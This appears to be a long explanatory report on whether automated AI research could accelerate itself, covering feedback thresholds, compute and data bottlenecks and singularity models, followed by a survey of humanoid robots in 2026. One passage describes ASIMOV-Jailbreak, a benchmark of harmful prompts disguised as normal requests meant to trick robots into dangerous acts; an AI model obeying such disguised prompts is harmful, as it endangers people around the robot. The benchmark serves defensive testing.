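Cunningham and colleagues take *r* to be about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They take the third number from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a doubling of software efficiency corresponds to about 4.5 points. The condition holds if each point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more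 productive.

To estimate the speed-up per point, they look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers little or no speed-up at the start, and use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported as the total. That works out to about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the total would have been more than ninefold.

The 9% is probably too high. If researchers worked 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast in the first half of 2026, as the better evidence suggests, each point was worth about 3–6%. Even that range may overstate the gain in research productivity, because labour is only one input to research.

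The 15% threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year (for pretraining at small scale) to tenfold. A rate below threefold would raise the threshold. If the tenfold estimate were right and inputs still tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point. The 9% figure would then exceed it, but 3–6% would not.

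An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the latest points probably helped more than the earlier ones. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests its researchers found the systems much more useful than before, although the starting share may have been tiny.

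The feedback was therefore probably still too weak to sustain an acceleration by mid-2026, but it is hard to judge how far it was from the threshold. In a note for METR, two of the paper's writers called their choice of values "very loose" and a first draft.

METR's later finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is consistent with this. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* explains why with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. Suppose the number is 0.6, so each improvement in AI leads to further improvements worth 60% as much. An initial gain of 1 then leads to 0.6, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5. This feedback more than doubles the value of each improvement, but it dies out unless people keep adding new improvements. If the number is above 1, each round is larger than the last. Research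 can pass this threshold before anyone notices faster progress, because the first few rounds are only slightly larger than the ones before.

Passing the threshold once does not guarantee lasting acceleration. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, the total would only fall by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary "growth spurts", with the largest gains where AI can check its results with few resources.

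Better AI also speeds up progress more slowly through money, by bringing in revenue and investment that pay for more chips and data, which improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this already happens within individual companies. Their 15% threshold leaves out this loop, so progress could accelerate with weaker feedback from software than that if AI earned enough to pay for rapid growth in computing power.

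### Acceleration without infinity

In the accelerating column of the table, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days. If the doublings kept getting shorter at the same rate, infinitely many more would fit into the following seven weeks. Software quality would become infinite about 19 months after the start, which mathematicians call a singularity. In the standard model, this always happens if *r* stays above 1.

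Ord shows that this result depends on the particular equation and doesn't hold for accelerating growth in general. Suppose *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes more as the group grows, in proportion to the logarithm of *A*, because they learn from each other's findings. The growth rate then keeps rising forever, but *A* is still finite on any date. In models where progress is continuous, only a narrow range of equations has both properties.

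That range becomes much wider once the model includes the time each round of feedback takes. Ord compares AI research to a microphone near a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder about every tenth of a second, because it has to cross that distance before it can be amplified again. The equivalent delay in AI research, which Ord calls the generation time, is the time it takes to develop a better system and put it to work on the next one.

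If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round makes a finite improvement, so the total improvement by then is also finite, however large the individual improvements are. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers that run on chips and take two years to double the chips' speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would be complete after four years, which would be a singularity. But if the second, third and fourth rounds took a half, a third and a quarter as long as the first, and so on, the total time would grow without limit. There would then be no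 singularity, even if each round brought a far larger improvement than the last.

By contrast, the size of the improvements hardly matters for a singularity. If infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into four years, capability reaches infinity even if each round adds only one unit. Ord concludes that accelerating growth without a singularity is the normal outcome.

In the last three months of Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, software quality would rise about 14-fold. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so if every improvement had to wait for a new training run, a single new model would have to deliver the whole gain. Companies can shorten some rounds of improvement by refining a model after its main training, but Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of gains soon unless slower parts of the work improve too. For instance, an agent can rewrite its own instructions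 and tools in seconds, but it is unlikely to get far without a better underlying model.

Rising growth rates don't prove that a singularity is coming. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, capability would grow ever faster but would not become infinite in a finite time.

As with the Epoch index, whether progress appears to accelerate can depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale that ranks players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A time horizon could even become infinite without anything dramatic happening, if an AI system stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test. Ord recommends that companies report their generation times, which don't depend on any scale of intelligence.

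Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through these phases:

1. Human researchers produce exponential progress at roughly the historical pace.
2. AI takes over more of the research and shortens the generation time, so the growth rate rises. This is the only phase in which progress accelerates.
3. The generation time reaches a minimum. If each round still improves AI by about the same percentage, progress is exponential again, but much faster than before.
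4. AI approaches some upper limit, and progress levels off.

The third phase assumes that the percentage gain in each round does not fall after the rounds stop getting shorter. If each round instead added only a fixed amount, progress would become linear. The plateau could be far above human ability or not far above today's systems, because the available chips, the training data or the basic design of the AI might limit progress long before the nature of intelligence did.

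## What could slow or stop the feedback?

Ideas get harder to find, which slows the feedback, and the estimates of *r* take this into account. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that fields well outside AI, such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, have also needed more and more research to keep progressing at the same rate.

Those fields kept progressing because they kept adding researchers. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold, but Chan and colleagues expect the workforce of fully automated AI research to grow that much in months or years. If AI software kept doubling in efficiency every 4.5 months, this growth would take about two and a half years.

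However, Bloom and colleagues counted all research spending, including equipment. An AI company with a fixed stock of chips would be increasing only its number of researchers, so each doubling of that number would bring less progress than doubling every input.

### Computing power for experiments

A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. If AI gave a company a thousand times as much research labour but no more chips, most of the new ideas would have to wait for chips to test them on. The extra labour could shorten the wait, though, by weeding out bad ideas or designing experiments that need less computing.

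How well labour can replace computing power depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, the same measure that Kwa applied to code and other work. Whitfill and Wu write research effort as

(γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where *K* is computing power for research, *L* is labour, and γ is the weight on computing power. The table applies this formula to a company whose labour grows while its computing power stays fixed, with equal weights on the two (γ = 0.5).

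| Elasticity (σ) | Research effort with 10× the labour | With 1,000× the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 2.7× | 8.3× | 16× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | about 330× | no limit |

If σ is below 1, a shortage of chips puts a ceiling on research effort, which rules out endless acceleration. The ceiling can still be high, and at σ = 0.8 it would let research effort grow 16-fold.

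Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to such a change by using far more computing per employee, computing and employees must be good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu got a σ of 2.58, which is high enough that automated research could accelerate substantially.

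The answer reverses if progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Chips that could run 100 such experiments can run only one once the largest model takes 100 times as much compute to train. Counted this way, experiments have become more expensive relative to researchers, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. Automated research could then accelerate on a fixed stock of chips only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

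Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on 27 data points, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu lacked direct figures for research computing. They assumed it was a third of training computing at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. By contrast, an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year in experiments and 10% in final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio stayed constant. If it changed over the decade, both estimates could be off, and the second could be badly off, because assuming a constant ratio means assuming a fixed number of frontier-size experiments.

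The dispute therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs using scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of small models and extended to large ones. But some methods, such as the transformer, help mainly at large scale, so their value may not show up in a small test.

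A fixed skill at extrapolating from small experiments wouldn't remove the limit either. Suppose researchers can trust experiments a thousandth the size of the largest model. They can then run a thousand times as many, but if the supply of chips stays fixed, the number of experiments is still capped, and a growing AI workforce will eventually reach that cap. In Whitfill and Wu's analysis, extrapolation changes the outcome only if AI keeps getting better at it.

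Similarly, making experiments cheaper may not let a company run more of them. Software that halves the cost of training a small model usually halves the cost of training a large one too. If the company spends the savings on a more capable model, and its experiments have to grow in proportion to that model, it can't run any more of them than before.

Choosing experiments more carefully is a more promising solution. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, Claude Opus 5.5 needed on average less than half the chip time that the best human experts needed to reach the same score. This is direct evidence that better thinking can replace computing power, although each attempt used a single chip, far fewer than a leading laboratory uses.

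*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses a thought experiment to respond to the argument that computing power limits progress. It describes an AI laboratory with as much total computing power as today's but far fewer researchers and much less time. It argues that anyone who expects this laboratory to make much less progress should also expect one with many fast automated researchers to make much more. Chan and colleagues similarly reason that progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed.

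This inference isn't safe. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, cutting labour to a tenth would divide research effort by 5.5, but increasing labour tenfold would multiply it by only 1.8. A shortage of researchers can leave chips badly used even if extra researchers can't make up for a lack of chips.

Spending patterns also suggest that computing power matters more than labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, and that share stays the same, doubling labour alone would raise research effort by only about 26%. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, attributes about half of productivity growth across the whole US economy to giving workers more capital, such as machines and buildings,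 and only about a tenth to private research. The comparison is only suggestive for AI research, where the capital is mostly chips and researchers are still trying to find out how much each input contributes.

Companies can relieve a shortage by buying more chips, but chip supply is also limited. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, while the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If both rates continued, the world's chips could support fewer frontier-size training runs each year. Electricity and capital may also run short. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

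An AI company could learn much more about σ by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions, such as varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. A company could also ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, which would be cheaper still.

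### Tasks that AI can't do

By Amdahl's law, the work that AI can't do limits how much faster research can go. But that limit rises as AI improves. If the share of work left to people halves every year, the limit doubles every year, and research can keep accelerating even though people are always the slowest part. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

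Their model also covers research outside software, which can change the result. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or hardware speeds up research in its own field by 0.7% and in the other field by 0.4%. Neither field can sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, which is enough. With more fields, acceleration can be sustained if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects exceeds 1. Higher output also connects the fields, because it pays for more research in all of them.

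In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that full automation of software research, plus 5% automation in other sectors, led to a singularity within six years. The 5% is a modest requirement, but full automation of software research is a big assumption. Feedback through hardware is also slow, because a better chip design has no effect until factories make the chips. Chan and colleagues note that there are no empirical data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

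Counting AI researchers can hide this problem, because the standard model treats enough copies of one AI system as equivalent to a better researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks, so doubling efficiency doesn't help with tasks that AI can't do.

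The same distinction applies outside AI research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models AI's effect on any field as depending on three quantities: the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Even very capable AI could therefore do little for cancer research if most of the research time is spent on clinical trials that it can't shorten.

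### Work that has to happen in order

Even a fully automated workforce might be unable to divide up its work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

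Trammell gives two reasons to expect the same in AI research. Some calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so a company with more chips can run more experiments at once but can't necessarily finish any of them sooner. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. That could be hard for a million copies of one AI system, because they tend to share biases. Trammell suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

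Better tools can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. An accurate simulator would let the factory's engineers test many changes side by side, and software for coordinating agents lets one project use more computing power at the same time. The result depends on how quickly such tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard model still holds.
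- If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

Past data are little help in choosing between these possibilities. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usbeen the tighter limit, so the limit on parallel work has rarely been observable. The limit on parallel work would matter most if the workforce suddenly became enormous, as forecasts of an intelligence explosion describe.

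AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with the same knowledge as the others, without years of education, and can read their complete experiment records. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain in how many researchers can work together. AI systems might also become more varied in their thinking than human teams, or more intelligent. A more intelligent researcher may need fewer attempts.

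Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time and seeing when adding agents stops helping. The problem could be training NanoGPT faster, as in METR's earlier test. METR measured the returns to spending, which fall both because agents get in each other's way and because the remaining improvements are harder to find. Holding the time fixed and varying the number of agents would help separate these two causes.

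Long training runs also cause delays. A company that had to finish each three-month run before starting the next could complete at most four a year, no matter how many researchers it had.

More efficient training can shorten a run or produce a more capable model, but the company can't get the full gain in both. If training becomes four times as efficient, the company can produce the same model in about three weeks instead of three months, or use the full three months to train a model with four times the effective computing power. It can also choose something in between.

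Companies can avoid some of the wait for long training runs by refining an existing model, which is how OpenAI kept improving its models while its pretraining loss stayed flat. At the present pace of progress, long runs are therefore a weak reason to expect a stall. They could matter more if progress became ten times as fast, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much repeated refinement can improve one model.

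### Data and feedback from the world

Language models learned most of what they know from internet text. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of this text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. People could write more training examples, but they may struggle to produce useful ones for AI systems that surpass them.

Mathematics and code largely avoid this problem because a computer can check a model's attempts and the model can learn from the results. If each check takes a second, one machine can do 86,400 a day. A biologist whose experiment takes a week gets only one result in that time, and random variation may make it misleading. Robots also depend on this slow kind of feedback.

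Many parts of AI research are closer to coding than to biology. An agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it runs faster. Testing whether a new model design is better takes more time and computing power, especially if the advantage appears only in large models.

Researchers disagree about how much data limits AI progress in general. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most apparent algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They also cite Ho and colleagues (2024), who argue that most algorithmic progress makes existing data go further. If so, data need not become a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that better filtering of pretraining data gives only a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about data for later stages of training, because AI systems could help design the tasks and tests that produce it.

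If feedback stays plentiful in some fields and scarce in others, AI software could accelerate without a similar acceleration in broader abilities. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this. Suppose each 1% improvement in software makes software progress 1.2% faster but makes broad capabilities 0.3% less responsive to further improvements. Software's growth rate would rise, but that of broad capabilities would fall, because 1.2 minus 0.3 is 0.9, which is below 1.

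Their best guess is that the real drag on AI capabilities is close to zero. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by nearly the same amount with each doubling of training compute, across many orders of magnitude. But the index is built from benchmarks, whose answers tend to be easy to check, so it could miss a drag on messier work.

Progress in narrow fields could also ease the data limit in other fields. An AI system that was good only at raising benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would be especially useful where each example is expensive.

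### What METR found at Anthropic

According to Lorica's summary, METR found no obvious bottlenecks in November 2026 that would prevent AI progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz writes that METR saw no strong diminishing returns, and that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could still hit a bottleneck.

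METR's finding is a good reason not to count on a limit stopping the acceleration within months. It is weaker evidence about a feedback loop that runs on software alone, because Anthropic was still adding chips, and Tadepalli attributes much of the acceleration to extra computing power for experiments. A company can put off a shortage of computing power for as long as it can buy more chips, and the difficulty of coordinating millions of AI researchers won't appear until it has millions of them.

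The public can see little of the evidence behind the finding because of Anthropic's redactions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can learn roughly what is missing, but they can't judge how strongly it supports the conclusion.

In a METR note, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham list possible shortages that could slow the feedback, including data, experiments, and computing power for training and running AI systems. They say the evidence isn't overwhelming for any of them. Figures on how much companies spend on running AI researchers would reduce the uncertainty, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on this.

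## What can humanoid robots do today?

By late 2026, one humanoid robot could sort car parts on a working production line without a person steering it. A start-up was sending humanoids to clean homes in San Francisco, but each still had a human operator. Makers were shipping more than 5,000 humanoids a month, though most of those shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and producing training data.

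### From camera image to movement

A typical humanoid has an electric motor at each main joint, a battery, and either two legs or a wheeled base. Some hands are two-fingered grippers, and others have five fingers. Cameras show what is around the robot, sensors in the joints measure the position of each limb, and a motion sensor like the one in a phone helps with balance. Some robots also measure force. Qiyuan Q1, a small home robot described in China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026), has torque sensors, which measure how hard a joint is twisting. These sensors make the robot safer around people because it can stop pushing when it meets resistance.

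A humanoid's movements increasingly come from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into actions. When someone tells the robot to put a cup in the sink, the network receives the instruction, the latest images and the positions of the joints, and returns a short series of target positions for the arms and fingers. Faster control software turns these targets into motor signals and keeps the robot upright. A moment later, the network receives new images and returns the next series. If the images show that the cup has slipped, a well-trained network will adjust the grip.

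A long job also requires keeping track of what is already done. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind uses one model, Gemini Robotics ER, to follow the whole workflow and another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, to control the arms and hands.

Engineers train a VLA largely on demonstrations. Usually, a person steers the robot through a task by teleoperation while a computer records the camera images and the movements. The network then learns to predict from each image what the operator did next. A small error can put the robot's hand somewhere that no demonstration covered, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. Engineers can reduce this problem by also recording how operators recover from mistakes.

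Recording an hour of demonstrations takes an hour of both a person's and a robot's time, and producing demonstrations has become a business. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) reports that several data production and robot training centres use Kuavo, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Leju.

Training robots in simulation is cheaper than training them on physical hardware. Thousands of virtual robots can practise at once, with a reward for staying upright or finishing the task. Engineers vary the friction of the floor and the weight of the limbs between runs so that the robot doesn't learn movements that work only under one set of simulated conditions. This method suits walking and dancing better than handling cloth or cables, which are hard to simulate accurately.

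Some makers now combine a VLA with a world model, which predicts how a scene will change over the next steps. Before letting go of a badly stacked plate, such a robot could in principle predict that the plate will fall. Counterpoint Research expects this design to work better in changing surroundings and to need fewer examples to learn each new task, but gives no test results.

### On the production line

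Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduces it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model (VLA). Its best-known result is a proof of concept with the robot maker Apptronik and the carmaker Mercedes-Benz, on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each into the right container. According to a Chinese technology news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the robot worked autonomously and succeeded 96% of the time.

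The report adds that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the duration of the task or the pace of the line. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 80% and 99%, while 960 successes in 1,000 would narrow the range to about 95% to 97%. The robot could also score 96% while taking a minute to place a bracket that a worker places in five seconds.

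A reader quoted in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) remarked that on an assembly line, the 4% of attempts that fail are what count. If the robot handled one bracket a minute at that failure rate, it would make about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift. Somebody would have to find and correct them, perhaps after a wrong part had reached the line. At a 99.9% success rate, the robot would make about one mistake every two shifts.

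Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the model improved markedly after a few weeks of post-training and did only slightly worse when it moved to the real Mercedes-Benz line. This is encouraging, because robots often do much worse outside the place where they learned a task. A few weeks of preparation is short for a factory job that lasts for years, but it would be long if a robot needed it for each new chore in each new kitchen.

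Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 tasks in its own evaluations, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. Depending on the type of task, the success rate was 30–100% higher than an earlier model's, and the robot worked 20–30% faster. These are relative gains, so a 100% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%. 智东西 gives the actual rates for three tasks:

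| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

In a single model generation, the robot went from being unable to do two of the three tasks to succeeding at least half the time, which is rapid progress. The last two tasks are ordinary household chores, and the robot failed at one a quarter of the time and at the other nearly half the time. A person who had to watch for these failures would save little effort.

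People may also try to trick a robot that follows spoken instructions into doing something dangerous. Google DeepMind published a test for this, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, with hundreds of harmful prompts disguised as normal requests. Gemini 4 Argon, a general AI model, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the older Gemini Robotics ER 2. 凤凰网科技 points out that the 99.5% is Argon's score, so it doesn't show how well the model that moves the robot's arms would resist these prompts.

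Other companies are putting humanoids into workplaces. The Chinese maker AgiBot has installed groups of its G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car components, and in March 2026 its competitor Galbot announced successful tests on the lines of the battery maker CATL. The San Francisco company Robot.com had placed fewer than 40 of its R-noid robots with a dozen customers by June, according to *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (Popa, 2026). The robots pack orders, load boxes and prepare workstations, using an AI model from the company Physical Intelligence.

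Makers' reliability figures are hard to compare because the tasks differ, and the amount of human help may differ too. *The global humanoid robot index*, from the industry news site HumanoidMegaHub, gives 98% for AIR, a wheeled humanoid from the Swiss company Embodied AI, and 99.9% for the company RoboForce. It describes AIR as "teleoperated from day one", so a high success rate in a factory may partly reflect the operators' skill.

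Humanoid robots in industry, warehouses and logistics were mainly in pilot projects, according to Ethan Qi of Counterpoint, quoted in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

### In people's homes

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, began offering home cleaning by humanoid robots in July 2026 at $30 an hour. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes a pilot programme open to 1,000 households, in which the robots vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the trash. Each robot costs $50,000 to make. The robots arrive by minivan, and *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that the company usually sends two. In early December the service was still open only to selected applicants, so 1,000 is the number of places offered, not the number of homes cleaned.

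A person at a central location operates each robot with help from AI. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, said in ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) that current AI can't fully control a humanoid. The pilot therefore belongs to the second milestone, work under teleoperation, and is better evidence about the robot's body than about its software.

Koch said vacuuming was "working pretty well already" and that wiping a kitchen counter was "pretty doable". But Ken Goldberg, an engineering professor at the University of California, Berkeley, with 40 years in the field, said he would be "very surprised" if the robots could do anything close to a useful job of cleaning a house. He said that picking up objects from the floor is still a challenge for robots, and that sweeping and wiping underneath things are very difficult.

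Koch and Goldberg disagree less than it seems if Goldberg mainly had autonomous robots in mind. A human operator can recognise a sock under a chair and decide how to reach it, which removes much of the difficulty. Google DeepMind's 52% result for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan supports Goldberg's view of robots that work alone, but it doesn't show whether Tau's operators leave a house clean.

Tau supplied its videos to ABC News, and one of them, which shows a robot getting out of a minivan, ran faster than real time. Goldberg warned that viewers can't tell whether a video has been sped up, whether a person is steering the robot, or whether the company arranged the room so that the robot would succeed once. Tau itself has said whether a person steers its robots. The other two questions matter to a customer who pays by the hour, because a robot that takes three hours to do a one-hour job costs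 $90 instead of $30.

The price is also a poor guide to what the service costs to provide. If $30 covers a visit by two robots, each robot brings in $15 an hour, which has to pay for its operator, its share of the van and the robot itself. Even if the operators and the van were free, a $50,000 robot would need about 3,300 hours of cleaning to recover its manufacturing cost, or about 19 months at 40 hours a week. If Tau charges $30 for each robot, that time halves. A start-up may accept a loss to find customers and collect teleoperated demonstrations, which can be used as training data.

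To replace the operators, the software would have to be reliable over a whole visit. Suppose cleaning a kitchen takes 20 separate actions and the robot succeeds at each 96% of the time, as Apollo 2 did with brackets. The chance of getting through all 20 without a mistake is 44%. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again could do much better, unless the mistake can't be undone, such as breaking a plate.

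Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) reported in September that a robot cleaning service charged €26 an hour and that prospective customers were joining a waiting list. The price is about $30, so the company may be Tau, and the report is doubtful evidence of a separate European service.

Chinese companies have begun with less ambitious home robots. The Qiyuan Q1, which is 88 centimetres tall and weighs 15 kilograms, is for companionship, entertainment and AI development. The same company's T1, about a metre tall, can switch between a wheeled humanoid form for indoors and a four-legged one for grass and gravel. Neither had reached customers by mid-September, though China Daily expected deliveries soon. The newspaper attributes the modest start to the disorder of homes, where the same cup may be in the kitchen one day and the bedroom the next.

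A small companion robot avoids most of this difficulty because it doesn't have to carry objects. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, has made a similar choice with UWORLD, a home brand for emotional companionship, education and entertainment. If such robots sell well, many homes will have humanoids that are not assistants.

### How many humanoids, and who buys them?

Counterpoint counted over 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). The third quarter alone matched the total for all of 2025 reported in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*.

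Other firms' counts differ widely. For the first half of 2026 they were:

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | over 30,000, from Chinese makers alone |

The IDC figure comes from Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), and the others appear in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). All of them imply fast growth. Counterpoint found that shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, and IDC found that they rose more than fivefold. But the counts differ so much that comparing one firm's figure for 2025 with another's for 2026 could greatly exaggerate or hide the growth. Totals for all of 2025 range from more than 13,000 (the research firm Omdia, in Fortune, 2026) to more than 18,000 (IDC, 2026).

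Sources may disagree partly because they define humanoids differently. Counterpoint's discussion of the market includes wheeled robots with two arms, while UBTECH uses a much narrower category of "full-size" humanoids, which must be over 160 centimetres tall and cannot be toys or remote-controlled. Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* reports that UBTECH sold 1,079 of these in 2025 and that no other company delivered more than 1,000. AgiBot and Unitree each shipped over 5,000 humanoids that year. If UBTECH is right about its competitors, most of those robots fell outside its category.

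According to the same report, UBTECH's sales of full-size humanoids rose 35,866%, a percentage that can mislead because the company had sold only three the year before. Revenue from the robots rose to 820 million yuan ($118 million), or about $109,000 per robot. That is far above the $6,000 and $13,000 that Patel mentioned for Unitree's models, so an average price for humanoids would mean little.

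Most humanoids are bought for uses other than physical labour. Counterpoint Research estimates that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment and performance or for data production and research. About 19% were for service and guidance, such as receiving visitors or working in automated shops. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehousing and logistics for 5%, together about 4,000 robots.

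TechNode (2026) reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the same months. The two breakdowns could both be right if "commercial" includes robots that companies rent out to dance at events. AgiBot's X2 is popular in that rental market in China, while Unitree's G1 sells best to research and education. The 70% figure is several times larger than the share of shipments that went to factory work.

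Growth since then has come mainly from robots that deal with the public. According to Counterpoint figures published by Infox.ru, AgiBot had 28.8% of the market in the third quarter, Unitree 26.1% and UBTECH 19.8%. UBTECH's share was about 3,200 robots, compared with roughly 1,000 in the whole first half. Total shipments were about 5,000 above the first half's quarterly average, and UBTECH accounted for more than half of that increase. The report attributes this to a new series of lifelike robots designed to interact with visitors.

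AgiBot, by contrast, shipped about 4,600 robots in the quarter, slightly fewer than its average of 4,850 in the first two quarters. It was also moving into visitor services, and Chimelong's theme parks in China may have nearly 1,000 of its robots by the end of 2026. Theme parks are a sensible place to start because robots can be useful there by entertaining people, and guests will forgive a clumsy movement.

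The work robots do in Galbot's pharmacies is closer to that of an assistant. Galbot's project with Meituan, a Chinese delivery firm, has moved from a pilot to regular operation. But a shop has fixed shelves and a known stock, so it is more like a factory than a home.

Chinese companies dominate the industry, with more than 97% of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode. IDC puts China's share at about 78%. Tesla and the American start-up Figure each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, according to Omdia data in Fortune. American forecasts of household robots often refer to these two companies, which have supplied only a small part of the humanoids now in use.

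### Placing the robots on the five milestones

Many humanoids have been sold, which is the first milestone. Claims that they have reached later milestones require more caution, because a robot may work without an operator in one trial and need one in its next job.

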